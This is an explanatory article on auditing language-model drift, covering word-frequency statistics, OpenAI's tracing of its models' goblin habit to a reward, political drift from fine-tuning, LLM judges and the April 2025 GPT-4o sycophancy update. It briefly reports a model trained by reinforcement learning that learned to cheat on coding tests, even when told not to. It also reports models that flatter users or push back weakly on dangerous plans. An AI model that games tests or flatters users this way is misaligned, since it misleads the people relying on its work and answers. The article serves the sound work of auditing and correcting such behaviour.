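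This is convincing evidence of drift if the auditor set out to test only "crucially", but not if the auditor found the word by searching a vocabulary of 50,000, because about five words in a vocabulary that size could reach a z-score of 3.9 by chance. The Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold to one in a million, which corresponds to a z-score of about 4.9, so "crucially" fails. Phrases need a higher score because there are more of them. For a million distinct phrases, the threshold is about 5.5.

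*Marked Pedagogies* (2026) uses a much looser rule. It compares the feedback that language models wrote on the same essays after being told different things about the student, and keeps any word with at least 30 uses and a z-score beyond 1.96. About one in 20 unchanged words would pass the z-score condition. This rule is acceptable for listing candidates, but each one needs further testing.

Knowing the word beforehand means having chosen it without looking at the outputs under test. The word might come from a user's complaint that a model keeps mentioning goblins, from the training data, from an earlier audit or from published research. Juzek and Ward collected 32 words that earlier studies had called overused, and an auditor who tested only those would need a z-score of about 3.2. The auditor must also decide in advance which forms of a word count. Someone who planned to test "crucial"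 but switched to "crucially" after seeing the results has still searched, though only among two words.

An auditor who finds "crucially" by searching has three options:

- **Test it on new prompts.** The first set of answers supplied the word, so a second set can test it as a single word.
- **Collect more text.** At the same rates, 1.6 million words from each model would give 32 uses against 88 and a z-score of 4.9.
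- **Test fewer words.** Only about 4,000 English words passed Juzek's minimum of 20 appearances. Testing 4,000 words lowers the threshold to about 4.4, which is still too high for "crucially". The minimum should apply to both models' uses added together, because a minimum for the audited model alone favours words that it happened to use more.

An auditor who instead controls the false discovery rate at 5% would report "crucially" if about 110 of the 50,000 words had p-values as small as its own or smaller. That many small p-values would be plausible after a major training stage but unlikely after a minor update.

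### When a frequent word is a verbal tic

A significant rise shows that the model uses a word more, but the word may be useful where it appears. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, define a tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". One answer can't establish this, so they require the expression to recur across comparable contexts or within a long conversation.

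Wu and colleagues propose different tests for different kinds of expression. For a single word, the auditor checks whether it is more frequent than in similar writing and whether it expresses a necessary distinction. For a stock opening or closing, the auditor checks whether it helps the reader or appears regardless of the task. Praise should be proportionate to what the user wrote. Technical terms often need repeating, and reassurance may suit someone who has described a personal problem. Wu and colleagues proposed these tests in a review and did not try them on new model outputs, so it is unknown how well two readers would agree on the results.

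The auditor can read all 75 uses of "crucially" and judge whether the argument depends on the point each one introduces, preferably without knowing which model wrote the passage. If it does in 15 of the reference model's 20 uses but only 15 of the audited model's 55, the entire increase comes from uses that the content did not justify.

Juzek and Ward tested whether human preferences could have taught Llama to overuse certain words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between abstracts of similar length and content that contained many or few of these words. After removing careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the version with more of the words. They report this as highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent. Their second analysis allows for repeated ratings by the same person and of the same pair, and its standard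 error is about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split is within the margin of error. (The very high z-score they give for this analysis compares the preference with zero instead of 50%.) When the version with more of the overused words contained "nuanced", only 46.6% preferred it. The experiment only weakly supports the idea that raters caused the overuse.

### Counting swear words in 200,000 transcripts

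Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026) reports a search for a short list of swear words in 200,353 runs by 102 models, where a run is one AI agent's attempt at a task. Vals AI, which tests models, searched the models' reasoning and messages but not their tool calls or the results of those calls. Only 14 models used any of the words. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro used them most often, in 8.2% of its runs, while its predecessor, V2.5 Pro, never did. On the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark, the newer version used them in 19 of 198 runs and the older one in none of 198, a difference far too large to be chance.

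MiMo V2.6 Pro's overall rate of 8.2% is less informative because it depends on the mix of tasks. The model swore in 133 of 198 runs of ProgramBench, where the agent must rebuild a program from scratch, but in only 4.4% of its other runs. The mix of tasks may also explain a difference between Moonshot's Kimi K3, which swore in 0.5% of its runs, and Ember-1, which swore in 1.8%. Ember-1 is a version of Kimi K3 that another company, Fireworks, trained to reason in about 40% fewer tokens. The extra swearing could be a side effect of that training, but Vals AI collected 1,676 runs from one model and 3,771 from the other, so the tasks may not be comparable.

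None of the 44 models released before 16 July 2026 swore in 60,949 runs. But newer models also wrote far more reasoning, which gave them more opportunities to swear in each run. Older models could swear too. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) mentions a December 2025 bug report in which Claude swore over a broken coding challenge.

TechSpot also reports that 12% of runs with profanity succeeded, compared with 39% of all runs. The 12% matches the success rate of a much smaller group in Vals AI's results. That group had 33 graded runs containing the word "fuck", none of them by Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small, and four succeeded. Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports an earlier count for that model. In that count, 46 of the 48 graded runs containing the word failed, but so did about 75% of all the model's graded runs, and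 96% of its failed runs did not contain the word. Swearing also appeared only in runs of 100 steps or more. Anyone using a word count to predict failure would need to compare runs of similar length on the same task.

Vals AI found no case among those 33 runs where the model used the word in a message, so an audit of the messages alone would have missed it. This supports Wu and colleagues' recommendation to count reasoning and final answers separately.

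### False hits and missed forms

A simple text search matches strings of letters regardless of their meaning. Vals AI had to exclude "brainfuck", which is a programming language, a gene called "FucK", and the text encoding WTF-8. Matching only whole words removed "mishit", but one "wtf" in test code still got through. The auditor should read a random sample of matches from each model and report the share that are false. If one model writes more code than the other, false matches alone can make the two appear to differ.

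Word forms that a count misses are harder to notice. Vals AI's count of "fuck" in Inkling 2 Small's outputs left out censored spellings. The model wrote the uncensored word 316 times in 2,655 runs, 241 of them in two runs that had got stuck. In another run it wrote "F*CK" 787 times. The share of runs containing the word, 50 of 2,655, is much steadier than the total, but it also misses any run that contains only the censored spelling.

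A change can be hard to detect when it is spread across synonyms. Suppose "crucially", "importantly", "notably" and "significantly" each rise from 20 to 30 uses. Each word has a z-score of only 1.4, but their combined count rises from 80 to 120, which gives a z-score of 2.8. The auditor has to define the group before seeing the counts, because it is always possible to form one afterwards from words that happened to rise. A word count can also completely miss sentence patterns such as "it's not X, it's Y", because X and Y change every time.

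The auditor needs separate word lists for other languages. Juzek found that verbs meaning emphasise, stress or highlight were among GPT-4.1-mini's most overused words in 24 of 34 languages. Spanish had four such verbs, so an auditor who searched for a single translation of one English word would find only part of the overuse. Automatic measures of similar meaning do not reliably identify the other verbs. The measure Juzek used rated the Dutch for "to finish" as closer to "emphasize" than *beklemtonen*, the direct translation. Tagging is also less certain in languages with many word endings, such as Korean, and in Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words.

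### When one tic replaces another

Once a developer suppresses a tic, counting the same word again will show that it has gone, but not what the model now writes instead. Paech and colleagues built software that detects banned expressions as the model writes. It returns to the start of the expression, lowers the probability of the first token and samples again. That probability moves to other tokens, so a princess who would have been called Elara may be called Nadia or Freya, and if most of it moves to one name, that name becomes a new tic.

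Models can also get round a ban on a word by using a slightly different spelling or a related word, as Paech and colleagues note from earlier research. Juzek also cites studies of people's scientific writing in which well-known signs of AI text became less common after public criticism, while other words that models favour kept rising. A word list from an audit therefore becomes less useful over time.

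Paech and colleagues also developed a training method that raises the probability of several alternatives at once. It removed 83–92% of the banned expressions from Gemma's writing and kept vocabulary variety at 95–102% of the original level. Ordinary DPO removed 80–82% and reduced variety. A general measure of variety could still miss a single name that the model has started to overuse, so after a fix the auditor should repeat the whole ranking, using the model from just before the fix as the reference, and check which words have risen.

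## How OpenAI traced its models' goblin habit to a reward

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains how the company found the cause. OpenAI could examine its own user traffic, reward scores and training data, which outside auditors rarely see.

### Two words that a researcher suggested

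After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The researcher named the words before anyone counted them, and ChatGPT has heavy traffic, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But the counts came from live conversations, so a change in what users asked about could explain part of it. The percentages also don't show how common the words were. A 175% rise could be from 1 answer in a million to 2.75 in a million, or from 1 in a hundred to 2.75 in a hundred.

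OpenAI did not find the figures especially alarming at the time. The figures were also a poor measure of the original complaint about overfamiliarity, since a model can be overfamiliar without mentioning goblins.

### Splitting the traffic by personality

With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, the creatures became much more common. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes users who met the word in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personalities, optional settings that change the model's tone through a system prompt. The Nerdy personality's prompt described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. All the other responses, 97.5% of the total, produced the remaining 33.3%:

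rate under Nerdy / rate elsewhere = (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. The ratio is based on total mentions, so one response that mentions goblins ten times counts as much as ten responses that mention them once each.

The split by personality pointed to Nerdy, but users choose their own personality, and those who choose Nerdy may talk more about fantasy games. Sending the same prompts to the model with and without the Nerdy system prompt would remove that difference. OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread "goblin" more evenly across personalities. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this reasonable but not enough, because internet culture supplies the vocabulary. It could explain why the model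 mentioned goblins in particular, even if something else made it mention them so often.

The system prompt might also have been the whole cause. The parts that OpenAI published ask for playful language, though they do not mention goblins. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, an article with the same title as OpenAI's, gives figures that count against this. They compare goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2:

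| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | GPT-5.4's rate divided by GPT-5.2's |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

If the Nerdy prompt stayed the same between the two versions, the 40-fold rise must have come from a change in how the model responded to it. The gap between Nerdy and the other settings also seems recent. If the ratio of 78 describes GPT-5.4 and the rest of the traffic behaved like Default, Nerdy's rate under GPT-5.2 was only about three times the rate elsewhere.

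### Comparing reward scores by keyword

OpenAI suspected that the habit came from training its models to follow personality instructions. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

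This comparison is informative because it is between answers to the same task. If tasks about fantasy novels tended to produce both goblins and high scores, a comparison across all tasks would show a link even if the word had no effect on the reward.

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI did not publish. If the creature words made no difference, about half the datasets should favour them. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. A sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would land at least that unevenly, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for 16 out of 21 and about 0.001 for 32 out of 42, the next possibility. With only 21 datasets, the result would be fairly weak, because OpenAI picked out this signal after looking at others as well. The 76.2% also does not show how much higher the scores were,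 and even a tiny difference can change a model if training repeats it often enough.

This comparison also cannot separate the effect of the word from that of the style around it. The reward may have favoured playful answers, some of which contained goblins. An auditor could check by replacing "goblin" in an answer with an equally playful word and scoring both versions. If the scores are the same, the reward favours the style, and other creatures would earn the same bonus. OpenAI did not report such a test.

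### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model was training under the Nerdy prompt, so it did not directly explain the goblins in other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI took this as evidence that the habit had transferred to responses produced without the prompt.

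Two rates can rise by the same proportion but by very different amounts. If the Nerdy rate goes from 78 to 156 mentions per 10,000 answers and the rate elsewhere goes from 1 to 2, both have doubled. The production figures are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's finding, since goblins became 40 times as common under Nerdy but only 1.6 times as common under Default. The two comparisons may cover different models or stages of training, but OpenAI did not explain the difference. The two rates could also have risen together because of a shared cause, such as goblins in training data that both conditions used. A control run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this.

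Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins, and varied the system prompt. One prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When they trained only under persona prompts, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts. When they first taught the model the habit with no system prompt, goblins appeared in 46.4% of answers under those other prompts before any persona training, and in 68.0% after it.

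In this experiment, persona training spread the goblin habit only when it was already part of the model's default behaviour. This makes it less certain that direct transfer from the Nerdy persona fully explains OpenAI's case, but Zhao and colleagues taught the habit with examples, while OpenAI's reward worked through reinforcement learning. In a separate reinforcement-learning experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model under an ordinary programmer's prompt, and it learned to cheat on coding tests. It then cheated about as often under other prompts, including one that told it not to.

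### From reward to training data

OpenAI describes a second route, in which a model's answers become training data for later models. Developers often save answers from reinforcement learning and use them as examples in supervised fine-tuning, so a small preference can build up over several models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward raises the share of answers mentioning a goblin from one in 1,000 to four in 1,000. If the next model is fine-tuned on these answers, it may start at about four in 1,000 before any reward is applied, and another round of the same reward could raise that to 16.

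If the developer trains the next model on the saved answers without the Nerdy prompt, that model learns to mention goblins as part of its default style. Removing the reward would prevent it from reinforcing the habit further, but a model trained on the saved answers would still learn it.

To look for this, OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It did not say how many, or how large the dataset was. Any large collection of text will contain some uses of these words, so an auditor needs to compare their rate with a baseline, such as the rate in the data for an earlier model without the habit. It also helps to record where each match came from, because matches would support the feedback loop if they were concentrated in earlier models' answers rather than in stories by human authors.

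Even then, a keyword search can only show that the data could have taught the habit. To show that it did, OpenAI would have had to train two copies of the model, one with those examples and one without, and compare their goblin rates. A keyword search also requires knowing which words to look for. Other methods can attribute a behaviour to training examples without keywords, but they need more computing power.

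OpenAI checked further and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tic words. It also found "frog", but most uses of that word were legitimate.

### The fixes and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. Nerdy had produced two thirds of the mentions, so the total would have fallen by about 66% if its users had moved to other settings and seen goblin mentions at the same low rate as other users. The drop therefore does not show that the model itself had changed.

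For future models, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. Its blog post describes the filter as covering data that contained creature words. On X, OpenAI described it more narrowly, as covering data in which creatures appeared "in irrelevant contexts". Deleting every match for a word like "frog" would remove many good answers about biology to catch a few odd metaphors, while judging relevance requires a person or an LLM judge to read each match in context.

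Both measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did in its non-Nerdy responses. This is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 got the habit from the reward, the fine-tuning data or both.

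When employees tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the system prompt. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, published the instruction, which was never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without this instruction, which an auditor could use to test GPT-5.5.

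Zhao and colleagues tested a way to keep a habit like this from spreading. While fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on goblin answers under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", they mixed in answers the original model had written with no system prompt. The share of answers mentioning goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.0%, while goblins remained common under the training prompt. A developer could use this method to confine a playful style to one personality, although the goblin test used only supervised fine-tuning.

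### Why a keyword search worked

"Goblin" is an unusually good search term because it is rare in ordinary answers and has few legitimate uses in a conversation about tax or computer code. A short script can count it in user traffic, reinforcement-learning outputs and training data, so OpenAI could follow the same word through every step of the investigation.

*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people noticed this side effect only because it was a single noun. It predicts that most other side effects will be shifts in formatting, in how often a model uses its tools or in how it frames an ambiguous question. That is plausible, because a reward can favour any feature of an answer. The essay also claims that rewards probably spread habits far more often than the visible cases suggest, but it offers no measurements to support this.

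The method had weaknesses even with a word as convenient as "goblin". OpenAI first counted uses of the word because one employee happened to notice it. A log-odds ranking of every word in GPT-5.1's answers might have found "goblin" without that luck, along with "raccoon" and "pigeon". OpenAI found the other creature words only after it had searched the training data, and by then it had measured the reward's bias using just two of the at least six words.

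An auditor who knows which word to look for can also miss the habit by using the wrong prompts. Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tried to get five GPT models to mention goblins by asking short questions, repeating each question ten times. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The article leaned against training as the cause and suggested that coding personas might sometimes bring the habit out.

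That conclusion was wrong, and the test could not have supported it. If a model mentions goblins in none of ten answers, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The questions also didn't suit the habit, which appeared in metaphors in longer answers on other subjects. The habit can also build up over a conversation, which single questions can't reveal. A commenter on the post had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and told it that they liked its goblins, and after that goblins appeared in every other turn.

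### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI gave no absolute rates for any model, so outsiders cannot tell how many users the habit affected. It also did not estimate how much the system prompt, the reward and the reused training data each contributed, which developers would need to know to decide which fix matters most. The evidence supports the Nerdy reward as one cause, because the reward favoured the words and applied in the setting where they were most common. The evidence for the feedback loop is weaker, since it rests on an unspecified number of matches in one model's data.

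The post also has no results for a model trained entirely after the fixes. Outside research has not filled this gap. In a review with a cutoff of 1 October 2026, Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models. To check the fixes, OpenAI would need to run the same prompts through a later model, without any instruction about creatures, and count mentions of other creatures as well as goblins.

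## Changes of stance that leave the vocabulary alone

OpenAI could trace the goblin habit because it came with a word to search for. A change of stance often has no such word. Suppose someone asks whether a city should cap rents, and the reference model answers:

A rent cap may slow new building, but it keeps tenants in their homes.

The audited model answers:

A rent cap keeps tenants in their homes, but it may slow new building.

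Both answers use the same 14 words, once each, so counting words cannot distinguish them. But readers usually give more weight to what follows "but", so the first answer leans towards the cap and the second against it. Counting phrases helps little, because the phrases that differ, such as "homes but", would rarely recur in answers on other subjects.

A model can also show bias by leaving things out. If the audited model had mentioned only that rent caps slow building, its answer would have been true but one-sided. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) calls this asymmetric coverage and lists it among the three most common forms of political bias in the company's models. A log-odds ranking might show that "tenants" had become rarer, but not whether the model's answers had become less favourable to rent caps or just shorter.

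### Economics answers that changed views on crime

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found that ordinary-looking training data can shift a model's stance on subjects the data never mentions, which they call ideological generalisation. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small datasets, mostly of 50 to 200 examples. The main experiment used 200 technical economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base. A Claude model wrote three answers to each question: one from a right-leaning school of economics, one from a left-leaning school and one in the style of a balanced textbook. Generating the answers with a model from a different family than GPT-4.1 reduced the risk of subliminal learning.

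The instructions to Claude ruled out political parties, politicians and partisan buzzwords. Graham and colleagues then read every answer to check that it was factually defensible and ran a keyword filter for stray topics. The data also passed OpenAI's moderation check.

To measure drift, they asked the original and fine-tuned models questions from many categories. An LLM judge gave each answer a lean score from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift on prompt p in category k is:

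Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

Here s̄ is the average score over repeated answers to the same prompt, with five answers per prompt in the main results. A negative shift is a move to the right. Graham and colleagues average the shifts within each category and define breadth as the range of categories whose average shift differs significantly from zero.

Ten of the categories covered political and social subjects outside economics, such as criminal justice, health, history before 1900 and personal relationships. In all ten, the model trained on right-leaning economics moved right and the model trained on left-leaning economics moved left, each by 0.20 on average. The right-leaning model moved by 0.32 on criminal justice. Both models moved much less on 46 control questions about things like jigsaw puzzles. The left-leaning model shifted by 0.05 on these questions,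 so a shift that small in another category is weak evidence of a change in ideology.

The model trained on balanced answers moved right by 0.05 on average. Compared with this control rather than the original model, the model trained on right-leaning answers shifted by about 0.15 and the one trained on left-leaning answers by about 0.25.

Training on data that was not about policy also shifted the models' political stance. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on 100 short answers about musical taste that preferred country to hip-hop, and it moved right by about 0.22 on average. Training on 50 workplace answers written in the style of a diversity-minded HR consultant produced a leftward shift about 90% as large as the shift from the left-leaning economics data. Nearly all the models stayed within one percentage point of the original on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, so a check of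 general ability would not have revealed the drift.

A small average shift can also hide rare but serious changes. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned one model on human-written explanatory pages from right-leaning think tanks, and its average lean moved by only 0.07. But on prompts designed to draw out extreme views, the share of highly extreme answers rose from 0.4% to 24.7%.

It is less clear how much of this extremity comes from the political slant of the data. On 85 prompts about subjects such as race science, the average extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 both after training on right-leaning economics and after training on the balanced answers. In a later run with more answers per prompt, the right-leaning model scored 0.40 and the balanced one 0.29, against 0.14 for the original. Training on dry academic economics may therefore explain part of the increase, whatever its slant.

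### What fine-tuning adds to prompting

Graham and colleagues also tested whether showing the original model a few training examples would have the same effect as fine-tuning. They put five of the questions and answers into its system prompt and told it to continue with the same style and values on all topics. This is called few-shot prompting. They repeated it with five random sets of examples and defined amplification as the extra shift from fine-tuning:

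amplification = shift after fine-tuning − shift after few-shot prompting

On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift. The right-leaning examples moved the model by 0.21, compared with 0.26 for fine-tuning, and the left-leaning ones by 0.17, compared with 0.24. The results for the ten other categories were less even:

| Training data | Average shift after fine-tuning | Average shift after prompting | Amplification |
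|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 | −0.01 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.04 |

Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will push a model. This would have worked for the left-leaning data. For the right-leaning data, it would have shown almost no average change and, on criminal justice, a move to the left. Few-shot prompting with examples of insecure code also failed to reproduce emergent misalignment. A developer can use the preview to find topics worth testing, but a preview that shows no change does not justify skipping the audit.

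Mixing in an equal number of ordinary assistant answers reduced the drift unevenly. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten categories, while the right-leaning model did so in only two.

Graham and colleagues repeated the work on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model from Google. Right-leaning economics answers moved it right by 0.04, and left-leaning ones moved it left by 0.09. But balanced answers moved it right by 0.06, more than the right-leaning ones did, so the judge's scores for Gemma do not show that right-leaning content caused the rightward shift.

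The researchers chose the test categories by hand, so the method can't detect a shift on a subject they did not think of. They studied two axes, left–right and science–pseudoscience, and used only supervised fine-tuning on models that do not reason before answering. They trained one model per dataset, and their confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for chance differences between training runs.

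### Can a judge with its own politics measure a lean?

The main objection to lean scores is that the judge may be politically biased. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 judged answers from GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned copies. The judge also had instructions to look for implicit signals, such as whether an answer attributes a problem to individual choices or to social systems. Other researchers might not accept such signals as a measure of left and right.

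A bias that affects both models equally cancels out when they are compared, but an uneven scale does not. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three LLM judges score a clearly left-leaning text, a clearly right-leaning text and a balanced one, with positive scores for the left. The average scores were 50, −62 and 16, which put the balanced text 34 points from the left-leaning text and 78 from the right-leaning one. Unless the right-leaning text was more than twice as far from the centre as the left-leaning one, these judges would exaggerate moves to the right compared with moves to the left.

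One response is to use several judges. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares the neutrality of the two encyclopedias, selected its judges partly for their different political tendencies. Graham and colleagues rescored their economics results with Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. They describe these as coming from three other providers, although GPT-4o is an OpenAI model like the original judge. Where the original judge's scores showed a significant shift, the new judges' scores showed the same direction in 97–99% of cases, but the size of the shift varied. GPT-4o's scores showed a larger shift after left-leaning training (0.24) than after right-leaning training (0.14), while Claude's showed the opposite (0.15 and 0.21). An auditor could rely on these judges for the direction of the drift, but not for which dataset had the larger effect.

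*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, used a judge model from a company whose models it was not testing. In a separate check, it hid the countries' names from the judge, and the scores barely changed. A drift audit can likewise hide the names of parties and politicians, so that the judge has to judge the argument.

Several judges may still share a bias, so the auditor also needs human ratings. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average score of three LLM judges with the average of three people on 100 answers. The correlation was 0.63, so the judges' scores accounted for about 40% of the variation in the human ratings. The sample came from the condition on which the judges agreed least, so the correlation may be higher in other conditions. The auditor can also use people's perceptions as the main measure. The Stanford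 Graduate School of Business describes a study in which the political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues asked users how slanted they found models' answers.

Judges can also mistake tone for opinion. When Graham and colleagues told the original model to be a market-minded economist, its tone changed strongly. This sometimes produced a high lean score, even though the model's views had changed less coherently.

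### Tests that need no judge

In a forced-choice test, the model picks one of two answers and a script counts the letters. Graham and colleagues wrote 159 such questions, each with a right-coded and a left-coded option. They initially listed the right-coded option first in every question, and the model trained on right-leaning economics chose the left-coded option 23% of the time. When they reversed the order, it chose the left-coded option 62% of the time.

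Fine-tuning changed the model's preference for the first option as well as its politics. Reversing the order of the answer options changed the majority choice on 18% of questions for the original model and 40% for the fine-tuned one. The rightward shift was 27 percentage points when averaged over both orders, compared with 38 in a single order. Auditors should therefore ask both models every question with the options in both orders.

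Existing questionnaires add a check that does not depend on the auditor's own questions. OpinionsQA compares a model's answers to 1,506 survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. The Political Compass Test places a respondent on an economic and a social axis from 62 statements. The table gives the results for the economics models, with the judge's scores for comparison:

| Measure | Original model | Right-leaning training | Balanced training | Left-leaning training |
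|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's lean score, shift (positive is left) | 0 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Forced choice, left-coded answers | 70% | 42% | 59% | 86% |
| OpinionsQA, similarity to Democrats minus similarity to Republicans | +0.047 | +0.008 | +0.034 | +0.072 |
| Political Compass, economic axis (negative is left) | −8.4 | −4.0 | −3.5 | −10.0 |

The right-leaning and left-leaning models moved in opposite directions on all four measures, so judge bias can't explain the whole result. But on the Political Compass, balanced training moved the model slightly further right than right-leaning training did. An auditor who used only that test would have no evidence that the slant of the right-leaning answers mattered. The country-music model gave a clearer result on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice questionnaire. It agreed with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament,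 89% of the time, compared with 24% for the original model.

OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of how people use a model. They also can't show what a model leaves out of a longer answer. They are most useful for checking a judge's findings, with open questions as the main test.

### Paired prompts from opposite sides

An auditor can also ask a model for the same kind of help on each side of a dispute, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and compare the two answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A Claude model graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and well supported, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. On the first measure, which Anthropic calls even-handedness, two Claude models scored 94% and 95%, GPT-5 scored 89%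 and Llama 4 scored 66%.

This method detects when a model writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. But the even-handedness score doesn't show which side the model favoured, so it would stay the same if an update made a model stop neglecting conservative requests and start neglecting progressive ones to the same degree. For a drift audit, the grader should also record which side got the worse answer.

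The Claude grader agreed with a GPT-5 grader on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. The higher agreement does not mean the models are more accurate than people. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed, whereas Claude failed those pairs. An update that made a model evasive towards one side could therefore count as drift with Claude as the grader but not with GPT-5. Anthropic also tested only single replies, mainly on American politics.

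### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, which includes agreeing with users to please them, is a stance towards the person rather than the subject. A lean score can miss it completely. Suppose the auditor asks about rent caps twice, once as a user who supports them and once as a user who opposes them, and counts how often each model supports the cap:

| | User supports the cap | User opposes the cap | Average | Difference |
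|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 50% | 55% | 10 points |
| Audited model | 80% | 30% | 55% | 50 points |

In this invented case, the average lean has not changed, but the user's opinion now affects the answer five times as much. The auditor should report this effect as well as the average, and include questions with a known correct answer. Without those questions, a model that has learned to contradict everyone could look like an improvement.

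Training on unrelated material can cause this kind of drift too. Graham and colleagues gave models 40 prompts in which users described delusions or dangerous plans, such as skipping insulin, and scored how firmly each model pushed back on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.74. A model trained on accurate food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine scored 0.58, and one trained on right-leaning business advice scored 0.51. A model trained on false food-safety advice scored 0.10.

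### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI began rolling it back on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run on fixed datasets, included tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, so they were not designed to catch a model that flattered ordinary users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares the results, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures favoured the update, but thumbs ratings had also been a reward signal in its training, so the A/B test partly repeated the measurement that had helped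 cause the problem.

OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's pre-release evaluations specifically tracked it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers who felt that something was slightly off did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the model on the strength of good numbers despite the testers' unspecific worry, and later said this was the wrong decision.

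OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. The company's fuller account, published four days after the rollback began, added that users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse. A test using only new accounts could miss that effect.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including personality problems, as reasons to block a release. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to early trials, and describe known limitations even for small updates. Hands-on testers can notice a change that nobody has a test for, but auditors then need to measure it. A paired agreement test like the one above would have been a simple place to start.

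### Measuring sycophancy in 2026

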